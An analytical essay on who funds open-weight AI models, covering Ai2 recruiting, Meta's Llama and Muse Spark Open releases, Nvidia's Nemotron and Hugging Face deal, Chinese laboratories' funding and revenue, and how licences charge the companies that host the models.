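Ai2's advertisement for the $159,650 post is an example of what open projects offer besides pay. The researcher would build a model that combines language with data from single brain cells, work with scientists who study Alzheimer's disease, and release the code, data and weights for anyone to use. Ai2 requires the researcher to commit to releasing them. At many companies, by contrast, nothing people work on becomes public, as Interconnects points out.

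Published work also brings researchers credit, as it did for the volunteers Lerner and Tirole described, but recruiters read the same papers. Large companies can see from a well-documented open model what the researchers who trained it can do, and the better the model, the more their next offers are likely to be worth. Reputation is therefore part of what open projects offer their staff, but it also helps those staff get jobs elsewhere.

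Freedom to speak is a weaker advantage for open projects than it might seem, at least in recruiting the most sought-after people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top researchers at the large laboratories have loose rules that let them criticise rivals and comment on the AI race in public. They generally can't discuss how their employer trains its models, though, while staff of a fully open project can discuss training in detail. For a researcher whose subject is training, this may matter more than being able to argue online.

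But access to compute favors the large companies. Zuckerberg reportedly told recruits that they would not have to worry about getting enough GPUs. Ai2 promises its postdoctoral researcher "substantial GPU compute", but on a much smaller scale. Even if only half of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to research, that would be about $3.8 million a year per employee. If Ai2 spent its whole OMAI grant on compute, it would have about $150,000 a year for each of its 200 staff, roughly one twenty-fifth as much.

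This affects what researchers can find out as well as how comfortable they are. Studying how a new method behaves in the largest models requires working where those models are, which is partly why Farhadi left Ai2. Researchers who study how small models learn, or how training text affects their output, lose much less, and can do things with Olmicro that would be impossible with a closed model. So open projects are likely to do best at hiring people whose questions suit small experiments.

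### Nathan Lambert's choice

Nathan Lambert, who left Ai2 in mid-2026, has written the fullest personal account of this choice. He wrote that he was "very close" to going into industry in the weeks before he left, and that he was grappling with the pull of money. He decided instead to look for a new way to work on open models. He did not say which companies he talked to or how much they offered, so we can't tell from his account how much money he gave up.

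He doesn't blame people who choose otherwise. He thinks some of them still want to be professors but fear missing out on the money their friends are making. He calls this a problem with the system, in which scientists can't easily get support for work aimed at the public good. His advice to take a different path is for people "with a safety net", which makes open research partly a job for those who can afford it.

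Lambert also argues that departures create openings. Senior scientists moved to closed laboratories while interest in AI was growing very quickly, and he says that he and a few others of his generation rose to fill the "power vacuum" they left. His own career supports this. He arrived at Berkeley in 2017 to study tiny mechanical devices, and two prominent AI professors declined to supervise him. He joined Hugging Face in 2022, wrote an explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback that spread widely after ChatGPT appeared, and came to Ai2 in October 2023, in his words "just about a nobody". About a year later he was organising Tülu 3.

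The argument has merit. An open project can give a young researcher responsibility that a company would reserve for someone with a longer record, and its published recipes help the newcomer catch up. But Lambert succeeded this way, and others who tried may have left research without writing about it. He also learned from colleagues who were still at Ai2. Luca Soldaini, who met him at a conference and told him Ai2 was hiring, is one of the ten who went to Microsoft.

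New people also need time to become productive. Lambert estimated that only about half of his time at Ai2 produced what he is known for, and that the rest went into building relationships and momentum, which often takes a year. A project that loses its leaders every two years or so would spend much of its time rebuilding both. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes some of the most widely used open-weight models, has also had departures, so even a rich company can't always keep such a team together.

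### Whether dissent in 2026 sent researchers to open projects

Many researchers at the large laboratories publicly criticised their employers in 2026. More than 1,000 people backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. OpenAI employees say they helped push the company towards supporting regulation. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three employees in early October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the three dispute.

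If many of these people wanted to leave, open projects would have a rare chance to hire researchers they could not otherwise afford. Curi reports no such moves, and the best-documented departures of the year went the other way, from Ai2 to Microsoft. She describes dissenters who mostly stayed and pressed their employers from the inside, which they can do because the best researchers are so scarce. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. A researcher who moved to a small charity would lose that influence, along with any shares they had not yet received.

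The dissenters' concerns don't necessarily lead them to support open models either. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast may see open weights as an added danger, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Lambert, by contrast, thinks a varied set of open models reduces the risk of a few companies holding too much power, and that safety research done only inside those companies is short-sighted. EleutherAI, which studies safeguards for open-weight models, is an obvious employer for people who hold both concerns, but with a staff of 15 it could hire very few of them.

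## Llama and Nemotron: open models paid for by a large company

Some of the companies that outbid open projects for researchers also give models away. The two most important American ones have been Meta, with its Llama models, and Nvidia, with its Nemotron models. Meta earns its money from advertising and Nvidia from chips, so neither has depended on selling access to a model. They can spend far more on open models than a charity or a university can, but they can also stop at any time.

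### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and the weights soon leaked. In July 2023 Meta let companies use Llama 2 commercially. Thousands did, including Goldman Sachs, AT&T and Accenture, according to Fortune (2024).

Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta releases Llama openly in a public letter in July 2024. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed model, because Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. He also expected outsiders to improve the software around Llama and chipmakers to tune their products for it, which would help Meta run its own AI. He wrote that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers then built to them.

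Zuckerberg also thought Meta had little to lose by releasing Llama. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes his claim that doing so "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for a company that sells access to its models.

Spolsky's idea of complements explains only part of this. Better free software makes Meta's apps cheaper to run, but advertisers don't buy more space on Facebook because a bank uses Llama. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, told Fortune that Meta's gain was "the big puzzle" and hard to justify economically. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion that year.

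Meta's decision to publish Llama is less puzzling given that it wanted strong models for its own apps and would have trained them anyway. The main drawback of publishing them was that it helped competitors. Both this drawback and the benefits were modest, so a fairly small change in Meta's position could reverse the decision.

Llama saved other developers the cost of pretraining. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run the first Llama, and Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Llama 3. Nvidia built Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B in October 2024 and was still building reasoning models on Llama in May 2025. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations by the usual rule of thumb. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed, that run would cost about $90 million, as much as three years of Ai2's OMAI grant.

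### Meta's retreat in 2025

Llama lost its lead before Meta changed its policy. Lambert listed the key open-weight models in his Harvard lecture, and Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1, from July 2024. The list has eleven later models, dated December 2024 to August 2026, of which ten are Chinese and one is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that such AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He had already said on a podcast a year earlier that a large enough change in abilities might make a model unsafe to release.

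Nolan also gives a commercial reason, which is that competitors can copy a powerful open model, adapt it or sell it cheaply. Meta was offering individual researchers hundreds of millions of dollars that summer, and a company that pays so much for know-how has more to lose by publishing the results. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much either reason influenced the company. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, and kept the weights private.

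### The terms of Meta's return

Four months later Meta changed course again. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its best model then on sale. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones.

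Nolan suggests less idealistic motives for the release. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness gave it a way to stand out, reassure investors and ask for political support. If so, the release was partly a tactic for a company that is behind, and such a company may close its models again once it catches up.

Muse Spark Open came out on October 15. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. Meta ran it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, where it just fits at 8 bits per weight, taking up 816 gigabytes. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, so with one machine reading at a time, the model could produce at most about 28 tokens a second. A model that used all 816 billion weights for every token would produce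 fewer than two.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training, which Meta added because an open-weight model runs without the safeguards of the company's own services. Meta offers the weights under what it calls "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, sets them out:

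- Developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement if its revenue has passed $20 million in twelve months.
- Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure, so it fails the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

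The hosting rule is stricter than anything in the Llama 3 licence, which required a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. That clause affected a few of Meta's largest rivals, while the new rule applies to the cloud companies that make open models easy to use and lets Meta ask for part of their income. Meta also runs its own service that gives developers access to its models, and it has a coding agent, Muse Code. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that releasing a model doesn't reduce Meta's sales is therefore weaker now.

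Meta has also held back a better model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Muse Wonder, which Meta had recently launched, will stay closed. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on its models, gave security and performance as the reasons.

In Meta's own comparisons, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, well ahead of other American open models. Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2. Chinese models were better at coding, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 scoring 85 on one test and Muse Spark Open 76.4. On a test of choosing the right software tools for a task, Muse Spark Open beat all of them with 89.2. Meta chose which tests to publish, so the selection may favor its model.

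### Why Nvidia trains models

Nvidia has a clearer reason to pay for open models. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead the work on Nemotron, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* (January 2026) that Nemotron was a "business decision" with two purposes, rather than charity.

Nvidia's first reason for training large models is to learn what chips to build. It has to decide how many bits its chips should use for each number and how quickly they should exchange data. The best choices depend on how people train models. For example, a model that uses only part of its weights for each token changes how much data passes between chips. Nvidia's customers know a lot about this, but they paid heavily to learn it and keep most of it secret, so Nvidia trains large models itself.

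The second purpose is to create more customers. Nvidia sells to start-ups, governments, hospitals and cloud companies, and Catanzaro expects each industry to find its own uses for AI if it can adapt the models. He compared this with the early days of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Nvidia hopes students will start with Nemotron as he started with CUDA. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a student, and suggested he try CUDA. Catanzaro rewrote one piece of a program in roughly fifteen minutes, and it ran about 200 times faster. A few years later, researchers at another university used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning.

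Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro, suggested that Nvidia also benefits when research on open models happens on its chips, because rivals such as AMD then have to catch up. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not trying to prevent competition, though he agreed it had a strong interest in staying close to researchers.

Of these two purposes, only the hope of a larger market gives Nvidia a reason to publish its models, since it would learn as much about chip design from a model it kept secret. Nvidia will probably keep training models to learn about chip design, but whether it keeps releasing them depends on a benefit that is much harder to measure.

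### What Nvidia releases and how good it is

More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron. Nvidia surely pays them more than the salary Ai2 offers a new postdoctoral researcher, but even at that salary they would cost about $80 million a year, more than two and a half times the annual value of the OMAI grant that Nvidia partly funds.

The computing needed to train a small model costs much less. Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, has 31.6 billion weights, uses about 3.2 billion of them per token and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, counting only the weights in use. That is the same as Covenant-72B and would cost roughly $1.2 million at the prices used earlier. The larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, will have cost much more.

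Nvidia published the recipe, code and datasets for Nano as well as its weights. According to Catanzaro, the release includes the results of expensive experiments on how to mix training data. Few companies accept the legal risk of publishing pretraining data, because other people may own some of the text. Lambert said that researchers looking for the best pretraining collection had long been limited to two or three choices, and that his team at Ai2 relied on Nvidia's post-training data when it revised its own recipe. OpenEuroLLM has since trained Prelude partly on Nvidia's text.

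Nvidia needed time to organise Nemotron. Its staff have a lot of freedom to choose their work, and separate groups used to build overlapping models and datasets, each needing its own GPUs. Catanzaro said the groups made better progress in 2025 once they combined their efforts.

Nemotron's results have been surprisingly modest, given Nvidia's money and its own supply of chips. Nemotron is the most used American open model on OpenRouter, according to Nvidia, but Nemotron 3 Ultra came last of the three American models in Meta's JobBench comparison. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, credits the project with ambition and strong people but says it still hasn't succeeded.

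Asked on a podcast why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on a better open model than Kimi or DeepSeek, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man." He thinks most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the others are spread over a hundred start-ups. He added that DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok had all fallen behind Chinese laboratories at times while spending more. Nemotron fits this view, but Nvidia hasn't published how much compute it gives the project, so it may also be spending less than its rivals.

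### The Nemotron Coalition

In March 2026 Nvidia recruited eight companies to help with its next models. The table uses information from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*.

| Company | Business | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and cloud computing | Compute, joint development of the first model, and its release |
| Mistral AI | French model developer | Joint development of the first model |
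| Black Forest Labs | Image-generation models | Skills in combining text with images and other media |
| Cursor | Coding tool | Tests based on real programming work |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tests of tool use and long tasks |
| Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab | AI search (Perplexity) and model development | Data, tests or expertise during post-training |

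Nvidia and Mistral develop the first pretrained model on Nvidia's cloud, and the other members join in afterwards. Linåker and colleagues found the same division of labour in other open projects. Nvidia planned to release the finished model and base Nemotron 4 on it.

The members can influence the model through the data and tests they supply, but Nvidia controls the hardware, the release and the product family that follows. None of the listed contributions is money, so the coalition is easy to join and leave, and it would probably not outlast Nvidia's interest. At least one member, Thinking Machines Lab, also competes with the coalition. The lab released Inkling in July and a successor, Inkling 2 Small, in November.

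### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, about 85 times the whole five-year OMAI grant. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Nvidia has put more than 500 models and 250 datasets there. Huang wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive had come to him while considering the company's future.

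*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Hugging Face's own profits could hardly justify that price, and the purchase makes more sense as a way to protect chip sales. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) describes it as a bet on open-source AI at a time when some of Nvidia's largest customers are becoming competitors. Companies that build on open models are more numerous than those customers and less likely to design their own chips.

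Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. These promises don't settle the concern Lee and colleagues raised a month earlier about who controls the work of supporting new models and chips. Gerganov's llama.cpp team, which works for Hugging Face, would become part of Nvidia. Nvidia could keep every promise in Huang's announcement and still give its own chips the best and earliest support.

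As of mid-November, Nvidia had not announced that the purchase was complete. The purchase was going ahead as planned, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's results. Nvidia has made only one larger acquisition.

### What changed when Huang resigned

Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board on November 12. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. NVIDIA said it expected its operations, customer commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. It did not mention open models in the announcement.

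Kress did so five days later, on an earnings call. IT168 reports that she restated Nvidia's commitment to an open-model "ecosystem" and its plans to expand Hugging Face. She said that open models were speeding up the spread of AI and cited the growth of OpenRouter, where weekly traffic had risen 35-fold in a year. That figure appears to cover all models on the service, including closed ones. Hugging Face's chief executive called Huang's departure a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open-source AI.

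Lambert had been much more pessimistic in his essay of November 14. He accepts that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support open models, but he thinks Huang was funding them generously as a personal bet and that the money "will very likely dry up" while managers concentrate on delivering chips. He also thinks that supporting open models takes judgement and connections as well as engineering, and that strong leaders attract talented people.

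Lambert also worries about politics. He expects more pressure for regulation, starting in individual states, and thinks that one serious hack with a Chinese open-weight model could turn opinion against all open models. If that happens, he would like someone with Huang's standing to urge caution. Huang had co-written an open letter in favour of open weights and was willing to use his influence to defend them.

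Lambert's last argument is that open models need several more years of support, which Huang's backing was giving them. Open models should eventually be cheap because many companies can host the same one and compete on price. But in 2026 the hosting companies could not get enough chips, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity, so there was little such competition. He thinks closed laboratories will win under those conditions because they run their models on a larger scale.

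Events since then don't show whether Kress or Lambert was right. Nvidia announced a new model, Nemotron 4 Super, on December 1, but that was less than three weeks after Huang left, so its researchers must have done most of the work while he was in charge. Kress's assurances were easy to give, and Lambert, writing two days after the resignation, offered no evidence of a cut. The next chief executive's budget for Nemotron will be better evidence than either's statements.

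### How steady a commercial motive is

A company that profits from open models doesn't need to win a new grant every few years or persuade a donor. Nvidia also benefits from having many customers, whoever manages it. But its gain from an extra Nemotron model is uncertain enough that a new manager could estimate it differently and reasonably spend half as much. A company's judgement can also change quickly under the same chief executive, as when Meta moved from open to closed models and partly back again in about fifteen months.

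Sponsors can also wait for others to pay for open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run Kimi or Llama as well as to people who run Nemotron, so it gains from models that others fund. This is the free-riding that Lerner and Tirole expected in open source. Linux's licence requires companies such as IBM to publish the changed versions they distribute, but no licence requires Meta or Nvidia to release its next model.

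More sponsors would make open models less dependent on any one company, and Amazon recently became one. On December 1 it released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Lambert (2026) says in *Podcast #21* that Ergo scores about 38 on one Artificial Analysis index, compared with the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and calls it the best an American open-weight model has been in a while. Inkling 2 Small previously ranked first among American open-weight models. Within seven weeks, three American companies had each released a model with a good claim to first place.

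Amazon's motive resembles Nvidia's. It rents out computing power and designs its own chips, so it can earn money whenever customers run a free model on them. Its chief executive told analysts that customers want a good open model they can control and that they worry about depending on China in the long run. A model may not have to match the best closed ones to meet that demand.

But Amazon's commitment is very new. It had closed its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July, and Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, said nobody had expected another model from Amazon. Ergo's licence requires some companies to share revenue with Amazon, much as Meta's requires large hosts to make an agreement with Meta. Lambert doesn't know whether such licences bring in enough money, and thinks the answer may determine whether these releases continue.

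Ergo and Muse Spark Open mainly help people who want to use a capable model. They are less useful for studying or repeating its training, because of the three companies, only Nvidia is known for publishing pretraining data on a large scale. If Nvidia cut back, businesses could switch to another American model, but projects such as Olmo and Prelude would have no obvious replacement for its data.

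## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Arcee: start-ups that release their models

Meta funds its models with advertising and Nvidia with chip sales, but the start-ups behind most of the best open-weight models have little to sell besides their models. Four of them are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax. These four made nine of the eleven models on Lambert's list of key open-weight models that have been released since December 2024. Each has to find investors or customers who will pay for work that anyone can download.

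### Who pays for the Chinese laboratories

Like Ai2, DeepSeek began with a patron. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, and the fund paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026. In June, DeepSeek took its first outside money in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, which kept him in control of the company. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was considering investing about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

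DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The two rounds total about $23 billion, around 150 times Ai2's five-year OMAI grant. At its rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $23 billion on compute in about seven months.

Moonshot has relied on outside investors. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google and taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-founded it in 2023. Its backers include Alibaba, Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot raised about $2 billion in May 2026. In July, after releasing Kimi K3, it sought another $1 billion to $2 billion and raised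 $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the value in Singapore dollars.

By September Moonshot was seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation and had filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong. It was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026). Zhipu and MiniMax had already listed in Hong Kong that January.

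The table shows how the four companies earn money. Its figures come from Sacra, a site that collects data on private companies, and the Chinese articles *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) and *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026). An annual rate is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12.

| Company | Revenue | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $1 billion, annual rate in September 2026 | Access to its models at very low prices |
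| Moonshot | Over $1 billion, annual rate in August 2026 | Access for developers, over 70% of revenue in June |
| Zhipu | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025 | Models installed on customers' own machines, 74% |
| MiniMax | $79 million in 2025 | Consumer apps, about two-thirds |

Moonshot's annual sales rate rose from $100 million in March to $300 million in June and over $1 billion in August, and the company hopes to reach $2 billion by the end of the year. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek publishes accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether their sales cover their costs. Among other AI companies, Zhipu's costs in the first half of 2025 were about three times its revenue for the whole year, and MiniMax's costs over nine months were four times its annual revenue.

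### Small teams

Moonshot has just over 300 employees, yet its Kimi model ranks well ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron, which has more than 500 people working on it. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025 and Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, had 883 that June, according to their listing documents. Liang said in a 2024 interview that nobody who built DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from abroad, and that most were new graduates, doctoral interns or people a few years out of university. These examples support Dylan Patel's view that talent matters more than money, although none of these companies is poor.

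Lin Junyang, who led the technical work of Alibaba's Qwen team, resigned in March 2026, and several senior colleagues left around the same time. Alibaba has continued to release models, but it has lost people with the same rare experience as those Microsoft hired away from Ai2.

### What DeepSeek's training figure left out

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. Many people took this as the cost of building a leading model from scratch.

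DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries. DeepSeek priced the chips as if it had rented them, so the figure doesn't show what a company would have to spend to own a cluster that size.

If V3's final training run accounted for the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is still cheap, and much of the saving was real, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

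Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses about 104 billion for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 25 trillion tokens, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano, pretraining took about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. At the midpoint of the prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assumed, that would cost about $40 million. Adding experiments in the same proportion as before would bring the total to between $170 million and $400 million. The cost could be higher, because the number of tokens is a guess and US export controls make good chips harder to get in China. Still, Moonshot could pay for such a model more than ten times over with the money from its two funding rounds in mid-2026.

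### How the Chinese models rank

When Moonshot released K3 in July, it said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. Independent results were broadly similar. In Mozilla's September survey, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's general index were closed and the next four were open.

K3 came first in a contest where developers compare websites without knowing which models built them, but it trailed Fable 5 on two other tests. On real software-engineering problems, it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5. In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Mozilla notes that the companies selling the models ran most of these tests themselves.

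In a test with several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41 percent of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent. But DeepSeek is very popular with developers. On August 3 it overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the company receiving the most requests through OpenRouter.

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in early December, about three months behind the closed leader.

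### How much they learn from closed models

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, saves a laboratory that is catching up some of the cost of finding good methods and writing examples. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said that Moonshot had collected about 3.4 million exchanges through fake accounts, and DeepSeek about 150,000.

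These are small amounts of text compared with the data used in pretraining. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token training set. But post-training uses much less data, so a few billion tokens of good reasoning could make a large difference there.

US officials later accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to help build K3 and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied both claims and credited its gains to its own changes to the model's design, according to Outlook Business. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over Anthropic's technology because Moonshot hasn't published K3's training data. Moonshot could not have learned how to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from Claude's answers, but using them could have saved it a good deal of work afterwards.

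American companies also use Chinese models to develop their own systems. Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for Inkling, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026). They could do so openly because Moonshot had released the weights.

### Arcee, Reflection AI and Mistral

Western start-ups compete for investors with much larger closed laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60 percent of venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

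Arcee AI, a small American company, gambled about $20 million, around half the venture capital it had raised, on a single open-weight model. That would be a very small expense for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Arcee could not afford a second failure.

Reflection AI has much more money. It announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* that it had raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia, Sequoia and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its staff had worked on Google's PaLM and Gemini and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It promised open models at the frontier and said it had found a business model to pay for them, but did not describe it.

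Poolside, a $12 billion company that also has Nvidia's backing, refocused on open models in 2026. In *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026), its co-chief executive, Eiso Kant, called this the company's only ideological decision so far and said he did not want every business to depend on three American companies or on Chinese ones. The investor Bill Gurley explained the interest in open models by telling Dotan, "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Companies that use AI benefit from cheap models, but the low prices make it hard for developers to earn much from them.

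Mistral, in Paris, is the best-established open-weight developer in Europe. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Mistral became known for open-weight models in 2023, then sold several of its stronger models only as a service. In October 2026 it released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Like Zhipu, it earns money by adapting models for companies and governments and installing them on the customers' own machines.

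### Why hosting may not pay for training

Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on a model, as Arcee did, releases the weights and tries to earn the money back by hosting it. Another company downloads the same weights and hosts them too. The laboratory's break-even price is:

price per million tokens = running cost per million tokens + (training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold)

The rival has no training cost to recover, so its break-even price is just the running cost. The table assumes that running the model costs both companies $1 per million tokens and that a better model replaces it after a year.

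| Tokens the laboratory sells in the year | Training cost per million tokens | Laboratory's break-even price | Rival's break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | $10.00 | $11.00 | $1.00 |
| 20 trillion | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 200 trillion | $0.10 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 2,000 trillion | $0.01 | $1.01 | $1.00 |

If the laboratory sells 20 trillion tokens, or about 55 billion a day, it needs to charge $2 per million. The rival can charge $1.50, a quarter less, and still earn 50 cents per million. The laboratory's disadvantage almost disappears at very high volumes, but the rival's lower price reduces the laboratory's sales. If customers want 200 trillion tokens of the model and rivals supply nine-tenths of them, the laboratory sells only 20 trillion and again needs to charge $2.

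The laboratory also has less time than assumed in the table if a better model comes out after six months. The $20 million covers only one model, and a company that wants to keep its customers has to pay for the next one too.

In practice, a laboratory may run its own model more cheaply than others can because it knows the model best, and some customers will pay extra to buy from the model's maker. But a large cloud company usually gets chips at lower prices than a start-up does.

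Moonshot first offered K3 only through its own service, starting on July 16, and had to stop accepting new subscribers because it ran out of computing capacity. After it published the weights on July 27, few people could run the model themselves because the files take up 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Renting two such machines would cost about $100 an hour at the price Cruz estimated, or nearly $900,000 a year. Most businesses that want K3 therefore have to buy it from a host, and Moonshot can ask hosts for a share.

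### Licences that charge the hosts

Moonshot's earlier licences required only that very large products display the name Kimi. The K3 licence, which Willison (2026) quotes alongside the earlier terms in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, is stricter. Companies that host K3 for others need a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million. Businesses that run K3 for their own use don't need one. Meta later set the same limit for hosts of Muse Spark Open.

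Interconnected, a technology newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Moonshot then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, according to a Reuters report that Outlook Business repeats. In August the talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how to check the number of tokens sold.

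A 30 percent share changes the calculation considerably. A rival host that spends $1 on each million tokens and keeps only 70 percent of its revenue has to charge:

$1.00 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $1.43

At that price the laboratory receives 43 cents per million tokens without running any machines, which would repay a $20 million training run once its rivals sell 47 trillion tokens. The laboratory can also match its rivals' price once it sells about 47 trillion tokens itself. In late July seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at exactly Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts would be expected to match Moonshot's price if they were paying a fee, though a shortage of chips would also discourage them from cutting prices.

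MiniMax's licences have changed with almost every model. systems-analysis.ru lists them:

- M1 had a standard open-source licence, which allows any use.
- M2.7 barred commercial use without written permission.
- M3 allows commercial use, but the maker of a product with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs permission first.

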